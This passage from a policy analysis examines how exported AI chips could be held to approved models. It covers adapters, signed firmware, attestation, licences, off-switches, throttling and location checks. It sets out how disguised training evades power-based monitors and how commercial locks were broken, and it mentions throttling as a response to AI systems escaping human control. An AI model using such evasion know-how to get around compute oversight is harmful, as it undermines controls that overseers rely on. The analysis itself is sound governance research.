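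The factor of one half comes from how attention works. Two tables of weights determine how much attention one token gives another, and only their product affects the result. An adapter of rank r on each table can change the product by rank 2r. Changing a 4,096 × 4,096 product in every possible way takes rank 4,096, so each adapter needs rank 2,048.

For a square table with d inputs and d outputs, an adapter of rank d/2 contains d/2 × 2d = d² numbers, exactly as many as the table itself. The buyer would in effect be loading a second model into rewritable memory, and a hardwired chip has no room for one.

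A much lower rank is enough when the two models are already similar. Zeng and Lee show this most clearly for a simplified network that only multiplies by one table of numbers after another. A single table can describe each whole network, and the difference between the target's table and the fixed network's table is a sum of components that can be ranked by size. With L layers and adapters of rank r, the adapters can remove the rL largest components, and the remaining error equals the size of the next one. If two models differ mainly in a few large components, a small adapter brings them close together. In small experiments, networks that had already learned something about the target needed a lower rank than random ones.

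The proof for transformers depends on assumptions that Llama doesn't meet. Zeng and Lee left out skip connections, which carry each layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. They assumed that all the tables are square and meet a technical condition (roughly, that they can be inverted). They also let the adapted model change its biases (constants added after a multiplication), which Llama's layers don't have. So 2,048 only indicates the scale for Llama and isn't a proven threshold. Zeng and Lee also proved only that suitable adapters exist, not that training would find them or that they would work on new data.

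They also show that if a network's earlier layers contain random weights, no adjustment of the later layers can make the network match even a very simple target. This is relevant to hardwired designs that leave the final step of the model rewritable. A trained model's layers are far from random, so a rewritable final step would still give the buyer some influence, but probably much less than adapters throughout the model.

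### How much do small adapters teach?

A buyer who wants a military assistant only needs to make the permitted model better at a particular job, not reproduce another model exactly. Recent experiments suggest that small adapters are often enough for this.

Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter can store by training adapters to memorise random sequences, which contain no pattern to exploit. The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits for each of their numbers, compared with 3.95 when all the weights of the same small model were trained. If that range held for Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 adapter could store roughly 10 to 18 megabytes (author's arithmetic), about as much as a shelf of long books in plain text. The estimate is rough because the highest figures come from models with a few million weights. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion, and its rank-1 adapters stored 2 bits per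 number. Soft prompts stored about a sixteenth as much as adapters of the same size.

Learning a skill also seems to take little room, though it differs from memorising random tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that even low-rank adapters match full retraining in reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each score carries very little information, so the adapter has little to store. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a project that used this method to substantially improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model for about $9.

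*Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to what an institution might want. It used adapters to teach small models which software tools to call for a task, so that the prompt no longer had to describe the tools. After training, Google's Gemma 4 E4B planned better without the descriptions than a baseline that had them. Quality rose with adapter rank up to 32 and dropped slightly at 64. The models also lost some general knowledge. Gemma kept about 80 per cent of its earlier score on multiple-choice tests, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen series kept only 61 per cent. This loss matters less on a chip with a fixed base model, because the buyer can switch the adapter off and get the original model back.

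More memory does not bring a proportional gain either. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) found that trained adapters typically use much less than their nominal rank, and that the share they use falls as the rank rises.

A designer can't prevent forbidden uses by keeping adapter memory small. Replacing Llama with another model takes about 128 times as much memory as a rank-16 adapter, so it's easy to build a chip that allows the adapter and blocks the replacement. But an adapter that teaches a model a ministry's house style is about as large as one that teaches it an army's report formats, so no size limit can allow the first and block the second.

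Public descriptions of the HC1 cover inference only, so a buyer would probably train adapters on other computers. The buyer could do this with Llama's public weights and a few GPUs. The adapters might then need some adjustment, because the HC1's weights are rounded more coarsely than the published ones.

### Leaving out the adapter memory

The simplest response is to build the chip without adapter circuits. The buyer could then adapt the model only through prompts, documents and surrounding software. If the model is split across several chips, the designer would also have to protect the connections between them.

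This would be a serious loss for a civilian buyer, because laws, benefit rules and medical guidelines change every year. The buyer could put the new rules into each prompt, but that takes up room in the KV cache and adds computation to every request. If the model had a more basic fault, such as poor grammar in a minority language, the buyer would have to wait for new chips.

### Accepting only signed adapters

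A chip could instead refuse any adapter that doesn't carry the seller's digital signature. Buyers could still adapt the model, and the seller could refuse to sign military adapters. The signature shows only who approved an adapter, so someone would still have to work out what it's for before it's signed. An adapter is a file of millions of numbers, and its purpose can't be read from them. The seller could test how the model behaves with the adapter or ask for the training data. But if the adapter is for summarising long reports, neither check would reveal that a defence ministry planned to use it.

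The buyer would have to submit every update for approval and wait for the answer. Doing so might also reveal confidential information, because adapters can store parts of the data used to train them. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in some training records and measured how much of them the adapter retained. After ordinary training on example answers, it retained 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent in eight-digit ones. After reinforcement learning it retained none, because the model almost never produced the secrets by chance and so was never rewarded for them. A health service that trained an adapter on patient records in the ordinary way could reveal some of those records to a foreign seller by submitting the adapter for approval.

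### Building in a narrow model

The seller could also hardwire a model that does only one job, such as transcribing doctors' notes or answering questions about taxes. A tax model would be of little use to an army, but other narrow skills transfer easily to military work. A translation model can translate intercepted messages, and a model that transcribes speech in a hospital can also transcribe radio conversations.

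A narrow model offers more protection if the chip also lacks adapter memory. Zeng and Lee's results suggest that a base far from the desired model needs a larger adapter, which helps the seller. But Tan and colleagues found that adapters on a randomly initialised model could store as much as those on a trained one when the overall scale of the output was adjustable. So an adapter can store new information even if the base has no relevant knowledge.

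Regulators have found it difficult to define technology by its purpose. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 US export rule on software that analyses satellite and aerial images. The rule applied only to software that met four technical criteria, including a particular way of training a network to find objects. The paper points out that such a specific rule doesn't cover general-purpose models, and that someone had already used free tools to adapt such a model to satellite images.

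The civilian buyer would need a separate chip for each job and would lose the main advantage of a language model, which is that one system can handle many tasks. Mask costs are another drawback of narrow chips. Liu and colleagues estimated $38 million for an eight-billion-weight design, so five designs of that size would cost $190 million before mass production, although narrower models could be smaller.

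### Training the model to resist adaptation

The last option is to train the base model so that it's hard to adapt to forbidden tasks. Henderson and colleagues proposed an early version, aiming for a model that works well for its intended purpose but gives someone with a harmful purpose no advantage over starting from scratch.

Their method simulates the attacker during training. In each round, the program copies the model and trains the copy for a few steps on the forbidden task. It then adjusts the original so that this training would have worked less well, while maintaining its performance on the permitted task. In the experiment, the permitted task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, and the forbidden task was to identify the person's gender. The attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings. The protected model learned the forbidden task no better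 than a model with random weights, and it could still do the permitted task.

That experiment covered one forbidden task on a very small model, and the designer had to know the task in advance and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues measured whether the attacker needed more data, but not whether the attacker needed more computing power. They left adapters and prefixes, the methods a hardwired chip's buyer would have, to later work. But they expected that an attacker could escape the protection by resetting much of the network, and nobody can reset weights that are part of the circuits. The method might therefore work better on a hardwired chip than on a downloadable model, but only experiments with adapters could show this.

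Later researchers extended the idea to large language models. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested two such protections and found that small changes in the attacker's training could defeat them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead removed text about biological threats from the training data before training a model of about seven billion weights. The model resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities, but it could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt.

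Removing knowledge in this way suits a hardwired chip, because the seller has to choose the model before manufacture anyway. It works best when the forbidden use depends on specialised knowledge that civilian users rarely need. A tax office wouldn't miss what the seller removed about dangerous infections, though a hospital might miss some of it. The seller can't block most military office work this way, because a model that couldn't summarise a report or plan a delivery would be no use to the civilian buyer either.

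## How could a programmable chip be held to approved models?

To restrict a programmable chip, the seller has to add a check that blocks unapproved models. The seller can later permit another model by signing a file, whereas hardwiring would require making new chips.

### Checking a model before it runs

The check has to start before the chip loads any model, because a buyer who could replace the firmware could simply remove the check. A complete version would have five steps:

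1. When the chip powers on, code that the manufacturer has fixed in it verifies the signature on the firmware. Engineers call this secure boot.
2. The chip compares the firmware's version number with a counter that can only go up, and won't start an older version.
3. The firmware computes a digest of the model's weights and of the program that runs them.
4. The firmware verifies the seller's signature on that digest, using a public key that the manufacturer has also fixed in the chip.
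5. If the signature is valid, the model runs, and the firmware blocks any change to the weights in the meantime. Otherwise nothing runs.

The version counter stops a buyer from reinstalling firmware that predates the seller's check or a repair to it. Without the counter, the chip would accept the older firmware because its signature is still valid. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, quotes Nvidia product documents that describe the H100 GPU as already having secure boot and this protection against older firmware. He adds that the counter helps only if the owner installs the update that raises it.

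The digest has to cover the program as well as the weights because a chip handles weights and other data the same way. In the multiplication y = Wx, the weights W and the input x are both numbers in memory. A buyer who could write programs for the chip could load an approved model to pass the check, then feed in a forbidden model's weights as input, as if they were a long document.

The seller could therefore approve only programs that rule this out. A finished chatbot server might qualify, but a general programming tool wouldn't, because people can use it to build any model. A locked GPU would be more like an appliance than a computer, and the buyer would need separate approval to run something like a weather forecast on it.

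### DeepAttest

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) is an early working version of such a check, meant to let device makers control which neural networks customers run on their hardware. It hides an identifying code in the model's weights instead of signing the model file.

Each device has its own code, a string of ones and zeros. Before delivery, the device maker trains the network for a few more rounds with an extra term in the error that training tries to reduce:

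total error = ordinary error + γ × (mean squared difference between f and Xw)

Here w is a list of averages of the marked weights, X is a secret table of numbers, and f represents the device's code. γ sets how much the code counts compared with accuracy. Many sets of weights work about equally well, so training can usually find one that also carries the code. The image-recognition network VGG16 scored 91.20 per cent before marking and 91.23 per cent afterwards.

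The device uses an enclave to read the code. An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents other software can't read or change. It copies in the marked weights, recovers the code from them and compares it with the stored code. If even one bit differs, the device stops the network. The device repeats the check when a program starts, when the operating system reports a change in the relevant memory, and at fixed intervals.

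With one check per 100 images, processing took 7.2 per cent longer on an Intel processor and 4.4 per cent longer on a GPU. Energy use rose by 4.1 per cent on the Intel processor and 1.2 per cent on the GPU. Chen and colleagues had to simulate the GPU's enclave because no GPU had one at the time. The networks they tested were also small. The largest, VGG16, took up 277 megabytes, while Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

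A hidden code is quicker to check than a signature on the whole file because the enclave has to read only about a tenth of the weights. This mattered in 2019, when Intel's enclaves had only 128 megabytes of memory. But checking the code requires secrets stored inside the device, which a buyer can try to extract, while checking a signature requires only a public key. The code also depends on averages, so a buyer who located the marked weights could probably change many of them without affecting the result, whereas changing even one would alter a digest of the whole file.

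### Checking language models

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to language models with 1 billion to 15 billion weights, running on a small Arm-based device. It gives every layer its own hidden code, which shows up in the layer's output for certain secret inputs. After every 100 tokens, the enclave tests a few randomly chosen layers.

Random checks can miss a partial change. If a model has N layers, a buyer has altered t of them, and the enclave tests k layers in each of r rounds, the chance that the change goes unnoticed is

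(C(N − t, k) / C(N, k))ʳ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of N. For a Qwen model with 36 layers, four of them altered and four tested each time, the chance is 61 per cent after one round but only 0.7 per cent after ten, or 1,000 tokens. Replacing the whole model is easier to catch. When Zhang and colleagues retrained all the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama, every layer failed.

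The checks made the models 8 to 9 per cent slower on average. Running everything inside the enclave instead made them 473 to 626 per cent slower. Zhang and colleagues also designed the system to block added LoRA adapters by monitoring the model's memory, but they report no test of this.

These results don't carry over directly to exported chips. Zhang and colleagues were concerned with resellers who might swap the model on a phone or similar device before a customer receives it. They assumed that the attacker can't tamper with the enclave and that the operating system is trustworthy. But the buyer of a data-centre chip installs the operating system and could make it give false reports about memory.

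### Tying a model to a chip

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) explores ways to lock models to chips, rather than chips to models, so that a stolen model would be useless on any chip but the intended one. In one method, software counts the clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly and uses the count as a key to scramble the weights. On a GPU with different timing, the weights come out as nonsense. Clifford and colleagues warn that none of their methods is secure on its own.

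In an earlier system, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), developers train a model together with a secret key. The finished model works properly only on a trusted chip that contains the key.

Both methods protect the model's owner against theft, but neither stops the chip's owner from loading a different model. A chip seller could use the idea to restrict a chip to approved models only if the chip applied its key to every model and nobody could switch this off, so that ordinary models would fail. Even then, a buyer who could train models on the chip could probably train one to work with the key.

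### Why can't the chip recognise a military model?

Checking a file against an approved list is a well-defined problem, because the file's digest either matches that of a model the seller has already examined or doesn't. The seller can take months to examine each model, while the chip only has to compare digests.

A list of forbidden models would be much weaker than a list of approved ones. A buyer could change one weight in a banned model, which would give the file a new digest without noticeably changing how the model behaves. The buyer could also train a new model that isn't on the list.

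To block military models in general, the chip would have to work out what an unfamiliar model is for, and the model's arithmetic doesn't reveal that. A network that finds vehicles in aerial photographs does the same multiplications whether its operator is counting traffic or choosing targets.

### What can monitoring reveal?

Researchers can tell some kinds of computing apart from the outside, mainly training from inference. Training has an extra phase in which the chip updates the weights, which shows in its power use. Ansari noted in an April 2026 survey of the field that nobody had systematically tested such methods against operators who disguise their work, but two papers have since reported such tests.

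*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, to distinguish training from other work. Its classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate on nine GPU models. The study then tested 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. For disguises that were not in its training data, the classifier's accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent, but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest ones.

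The classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. Training might be rare on chips sold for public services, in which case most alarms would be false. Suppose an inspector checks a million runs and 1,000 of them are training. At the published rates, the classifier would find 989 of these but also raise about 30,600 false alarms, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be real (author's arithmetic). A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more training.

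The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the method works only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around a GPU's power cable. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They used a single H200 GPU, so it isn't clear how well their method works on other hardware.

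Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The hardest to detect hid small LoRA updates among large amounts of ordinary inference. A classifier trained on the other three disguises but not this one caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

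These methods would suit a seller who forbids any training on the exported chips, including the training of adapters. They don't help against a buyer who trains a military model elsewhere and only runs it on the chips, because the chips are then doing inference, just as they would with a permitted model. Rahman and Tajdari mention a method called WAVE that can tell families of inference work apart with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but taking its measurements makes the work last 13 to 54 times as long.

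*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an approach that is closer to an approved list. The operator declares what a GPU is doing, and a detector checks whether the GPU's supply current fits the declaration. The detector does not need prior examples of training or disguised work. But nobody can tell from a match who will use the results.

### What would an approved list cost the buyer?

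An approved list suits a buyer who installs one model and doesn't change it for years. A buyer who updates often would need many approvals, because even a small change produces a new digest. The seller would have to sign each new release, each copy rounded to a different precision and each repair to the program that runs the model. A health ministry that revised ten adapters every month would need 120 approvals a year for the adapters alone. If someone found a security flaw in the approved program, the ministry would have to keep using the flawed version or stop work until the seller signed the repair.

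Buyers may also have to disclose their algorithms to get work approved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that need a valid signature for each piece of work, and warns that a verifier may find it difficult to approve the work without substantial access to the algorithms. A buyer might not want a foreign seller to have that access.

The buyer also couldn't use the chips for training. Training changes the weights at every step, so the chip would immediately be running weights that nobody had signed. A country that wanted to develop its own language model would need other chips. The seller could allow some training, but the chip would then have to run unapproved weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example of a looser rule, in which firmware blocks training spread over more than 16 GPUs.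 The buyer could then train adapters but not a large new model.

Hidden codes like those in DeepAttest would add work, because the seller must briefly retrain each new model to insert the code. If every chip in an order of a million had its own code, the seller would have to make a million versions of each update. One code for the whole order would avoid this, but a buyer who extracted it from one chip could use it on all of them.

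An approved list protects the buyer against being cut off. If the two countries fall out, the seller can refuse to sign new models, but those it has already signed will keep running. To be able to stop those too, the seller needs some form of continuing control.

### Licences that run out

The usual proposal is an operating licence. In Petrie's 2024 design, which he calls offline licensing, the licence is a small file that a regulator signs. It contains one chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks by which a chip works. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the identity number matches its own and that it hasn't used the licence before. It then starts work, counts down the allowance and stops at zero until it receives another licence.

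Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. That would last just under six days of continuous use at two billion cycles a second (author's arithmetic). The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

Petrie estimated that a firmware update could add licensing to some existing chips within a year. But the chip has to record which licences it has used, in memory that its owner can't rewrite. Chips often use tiny fuses for this, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, so the regulator might have to issue fewer, larger licences. Buyers could also save up licences in case of an embargo. The regulator could respond by asking for signed evidence from the chips that they had used up their old licences.

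This kind of licence limits how much computing a chip does, but not which model it runs. A regulator could ask applicants what the computing is for, but nothing in the chip would check the answer. Petrie thinks this makes licensing easier to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some GPUs in 2021, because the chip doesn't have to distinguish between types of work.

A licence could in principle also contain the digest of an approved model, which would make it a temporary approval for that model alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this workload approval, rates its feasibility as medium and expects it to take two to five years. It also warns that the restriction could be very difficult to make robust on existing hardware.

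### Thousands of off-switches

A check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the licence check into the chip's circuits instead and repeating it thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, or "security block", controls a small but essential function, such as sending data left or right.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip's owner passes it to the regulator. The regulator signs a licence for that number. The block verifies the signature with a public key in mask ROM and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the function it controls and the chip's calculations go wrong.

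The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice, because each new licence has to match a different number, so the blocks don't need to remember old licences. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

Like the firmware version, this design limits only how much a chip computes. Petrie mentions licences for specific model weights as future work, but a block that controls one switch handles only a small part of the data passing through the chip, so it can't identify the model. Some other part of the chip would have to compute the model's digest and pass it to the blocks in a form that the buyer couldn't fake.

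### A separate processor for the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a second, smaller processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari explains that this guarantee processor would monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls one version an interlock, which has the advantage that nobody has to trust what happens inside the AI chip.

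This arrangement would suit an approved-model check because a model's weights must go through the guarantee processor when they are loaded. The same processor could also count computations, limit where the chip works and require a current licence for certain kinds of work. No other proposal in this group could restrict the model, the amount of computing and the location together.

A programmable chip's rules could change after delivery. The chip's owner could have the power to change them, or a group of governments could share that power. A seller and a buyer might agree that neither can change the rules alone, which would protect the buyer from a sudden shutdown.

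If someone tried to break in, the enclosure could permanently disable the AI chip. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much constantly inspecting data would slow the chip.

### Slowing a chip down

A chip could also run unapproved work slowly instead of refusing it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to slow a GPU while it is running. The paper is concerned more with AI systems that escape human control than with exports, but a seller could use the same circuits.

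Researchers simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU and restricted different parts of its memory system. Cutting the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares, to an eighth of its size reduced the speed of prompt processing by up to 80 per cent but had almost no effect on answer generation. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly reduced the speed of answer generation but had little effect on prompt processing. The changes need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, which is negligible on a GPU.

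Throttling limits how fast a chip runs any model. To slow only unapproved models, the chip would still need to check whether a model is approved. Slowing unapproved models might be easier for a buyer to accept than blocking them, because a mistake in the approved list would then delay a hospital's work, for example, without stopping it.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check uses the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is usually much nearer. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

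Because the owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, the check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location reports could help keep chips from reaching untrusted users. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, concerns such checks. Location checks limit where a chip works but not what it runs, and they are too coarse to show whether a chip is in a hospital or an army base in the same city.

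### Which of these mechanisms exist?

Ansari rates each of his 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering work but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, or speculative. None of the 20 is a list of approved models. The closest is workload attestation, in which a chip's enclave proves to a regulator what the chip has been running.

| Mechanism | What it limits | New hardware? | Ansari's rating |
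|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-model check | Which model | Not for a basic version | Not rated; workload attestation requires research and development |
| Operating licence in firmware | How much computing | No | Near-term on existing security features; a version that withstands states requires research and development |
| Embedded off-switches | How much computing | Yes | Requires research and development |
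| Flexible guarantees | Model, amount and place | Yes | Requires research and development |
| Throttling | Speed | Yes | Published after the survey; simulated only |
| Location checks | Where | Not for the software version | Near-term in software; a tamper-resistant version requires research and development |

The mechanisms that Ansari considers deployable now are mostly administrative, such as export controls, inspections and cloud providers' records. He also includes workload classification, as long as the operator cooperates. He calls it speculative to require signatures from several parties before a large training run can begin. He considers remote disablement technically a matter for research and politically speculative.

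Chips already on sale have some of the features an approved-model check would need. Besides secure boot, the H100 has secret keys that Nvidia builds in during manufacture, and it can sign a report on its own state. A seller could use such reports to confirm remotely that a chip has the current firmware. But the H100's protected mode didn't cover work spread over several GPUs, which larger models need, and Nvidia had only suggested adding this in its next generation.

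Ansari cites CNAS's estimate that mechanisms in the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them. If a manufacturer had started in 2026, such chips would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034 (author's arithmetic). Until then, a seller would have to rely on firmware.

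## How long would a lock hold against a buyer who owns the chip?

A seller who relies on firmware gives the buyer the lock and unlimited time to study it. A bank with a login page can count wrong guesses, block an attacker and repair a flaw the same day. The seller of an exported chip can do none of this if the buyer disconnects the chip and works on it in a laboratory. The buyer can repeat an attack thousands of times, and ruining 1,000 chips while learning would use up only 0.1 per cent of an order of a million. The chip's physical defences are also fixed at manufacture, while the buyer's tools keep improving.

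Microsoft's engineers had to protect the Xbox One, a games console, against attacks by its owners. Chen (2019), one of those engineers, explains in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that the processor could not trust any data it read from the console's flash storage, hard drive or main memory. An approved-model check would have a similar difficulty, because a GPU keeps a model's weights in memory chips beside the processor.

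People who design or study hardware controls acknowledge that current designs are vulnerable to attack. Petrie describes his 2024 firmware licensing design as "susceptible to physical hardware attacks" unless the manufacturer adds further hardware. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that existing mechanisms "must be significantly hardened to defend against well-resourced attackers". Ansari quotes a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", and the proposal for a separate guarantee processor, which says that "early versions may need to compromise on security". A determined state could therefore probably unlock one chip of almost any current design, but unlocking the rest might not be worth the money.

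### When does breaking the lock pay?

Suppose a buyer wants to unlock N chips. It spends F once to find a way of breaking the lock, including wages, equipment and ruined chips. It then spends c on each chip it unlocks, and each unlocked chip is worth v to it. Breaking the lock pays when

F + cN < vN

or, dividing by N, when F/N + c < v. The one-time cost is spread over all the chips, but the cost per chip is not. The table works this out for a million chips, with figures chosen only for illustration.

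| | Cheap step per chip | Costly step per chip |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost, F | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost per chip, c | $10 | $20,000 |
| Cost of unlocking a million chips | $110 million | $20.1 billion |
| Gain at v = $5,000 per chip | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Does it pay? | Yes, about 45 times over | No |

With the cheap step, the buyer recovers its costs after about 20,000 chips. Even if the seller made the first break 40 times more expensive, raising F to $4 billion, breaking the lock would still pay. With the costly step, it wouldn't pay even if F were zero. For a large order, whether the buyer has to repeat the work on every chip therefore matters more to the seller than how hard the first break is.

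Time, as well as money, can limit the buyer. If each laboratory could alter one chip a day, 100 laboratories would need about 27 years to alter a million chips, but 100 days for 10,000.

The buyer may not need a million chips. An army that needs 10,000 for one project and can't get them elsewhere might value each at $50,000. At the costly step's price, unlocking them would cost $300 million and gain the army $500 million. A lock can therefore protect most of an order and still fail to stop a small military project. The price of other chips limits v, because nobody would pay more to unlock a chip than to buy an equivalent one without a lock. An embargo that made other chips scarce would raise that limit.

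### Applying the test to each design

If the flaw is in the software of a firmware check, defeating the check on many chips costs little, because the buyer has to find the flaw only once and can then use it on every chip with the same firmware. Petrie considers attacks that cost little to apply to thousands of chips the most important ones to prevent. He points out that a single flawed release, once the manufacturer has signed it, remains usable on any chip that hasn't since installed a later version and raised its version counter. Physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, so they would probably cost more per chip.

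A stolen signing key is also easy to use, because its holder can approve any model. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one theft isn't enough. In his later design for off-switches in the circuits, he suggests a different key for each batch of chips. If the seller divided a million chips into 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips. At $5,000 each, they would be worth $50 million, less than the $100 million break in the table. The protection disappears if the seller keeps all 100 keys in the same place, or if the batches share a software flaw.

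Controls spread through the circuits aim to raise the cost per chip. An attacker usually has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time, but Petrie argues that his off-switches reverse this, because the attacker must get past every block without damaging the chip. Suppose the attacker succeeds with 99.9 per cent of the blocks and a single failure ruins the chip. The chance of getting past all 10,000 blocks is

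0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000 (author's arithmetic). The attacker would ruin far more chips than it unlocked.

That calculation treats each block as a separate obstacle. A mistake in the blocks' shared design, or a weakness in their cryptography, could defeat them all at once. Petrie therefore proposes building several kinds of block into each chip, including some that use no cryptography. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against physical attack. He considers sabotage during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because one hidden change could affect a whole production run. To catch such changes, Petrie would audit the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with it.

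His main aim is to protect groups of more than 10,000 chips against a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. That budget comes to $100,000 a chip for 10,000 chips, but only $1,000 a chip for a million. He also assumes that the project doesn't belong to a state, and calls resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips the more ambitious goal. A national government that bought a million chips would be that kind of opponent.

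With a hardwired chip, c is the full price of a replacement, and the chips the buyer already owns don't reduce it. For most military work, using adapters and prompts would be much cheaper than replacing the chips.

### How long have commercial locks lasted?

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is the closest commercial comparison with a model lock, because it was meant to restrict one kind of work on a programmable GPU and leave the rest alone. Miners used GPUs to earn Ethereum, a digital currency, and gamers couldn't find cards. Nvidia reduced the mining speed of its RTX 3060 card in February 2021 and extended the limit that May to newly made cards of three other models, according to its *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

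Nvidia had described the first limit as a "secure handshake" between the chip, its firmware and the software that controls it, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. The limit lasted about three weeks. PCGamesN's *Nvidia admits it accidentally unlocked the RTX 3060 for crypto miners* reports that Nvidia then published software that removed it in some configurations, and that the company called this an accident. Nvidia withdrew the software, but copies were already circulating.

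Later versions of the limiter held up better. Miners recovered 70 to 80 per cent of full speed on some cards within weeks, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*. ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* reports that Nvidia's finance chief gave an assurance that they would not get the rest. They did in May 2022, after a full year by the count in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Anyone with a restricted card could then download the unlocking program, so the cost per card was close to zero.

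The PlayStation 3 accepted only software that Sony had signed. In January 2011, about four years after the console went on sale, a hacker published Sony's secret key, according to the BBC's *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key*. Anyone with the key could then sign software for any PlayStation 3. A member of the group behind the original discovery said Sony could fix the problem only with new hardware. He also said the group began its work because Sony had removed an option that let owners run the Linux operating system. A chip seller who withdrew a permitted use after delivery might likewise give a cooperative buyer a reason to attack the lock.

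The Xbox One's security lasted more than 12 years. In 2026 a security researcher showed how to take control of the console, but the technique works only on the 2013 model and requires several hardware modifications to each console, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026). Microsoft can't fix the flaw with a software update, but someone who owned a million consoles would have to modify them one by one.

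Between these extremes are devices that customers buy to unlock a single console. A group called Team Xecuter sold them for the Nintendo Switch and other consoles, and released new ones as manufacturers added protections. The US Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced* puts the industry's losses at more than $65 million. Customers were willing to buy a device for each console, presumably because free games were worth more to them than the device cost.

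Console owners and miners had far less money than a state, so these periods may overestimate how long a lock would hold against a state. On the other hand, anyone who owned one of the millions of consoles sold could look for a flaw and publish it, while only a few organisations might have access to exported data-centre chips. A lock on those chips might therefore last longer. A state that broke a lock would have good reason to keep it secret, and the seller might not find out for years.

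### Data-centre chips and physical access

Findings from October 2025 concern hardware closer to exported AI chips. Researchers with physical access to servers obtained data from enclaves, which confidential computing uses to keep data secret even from the company that operates the server. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* identifies the affected products as Nvidia's, AMD's and Intel's. One affected generation of Intel processors had been on sale for less than three years.

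The manufacturers' replies matter more to a chip seller than the findings do. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company does not plan to provide mitigations because it did not design the feature to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Both companies designed these products mainly for cloud customers, who rarely expect their provider to attack its own servers in a laboratory. An exporter who wanted trustworthy reports on which model a chip was running would need protection from that kind of attack.

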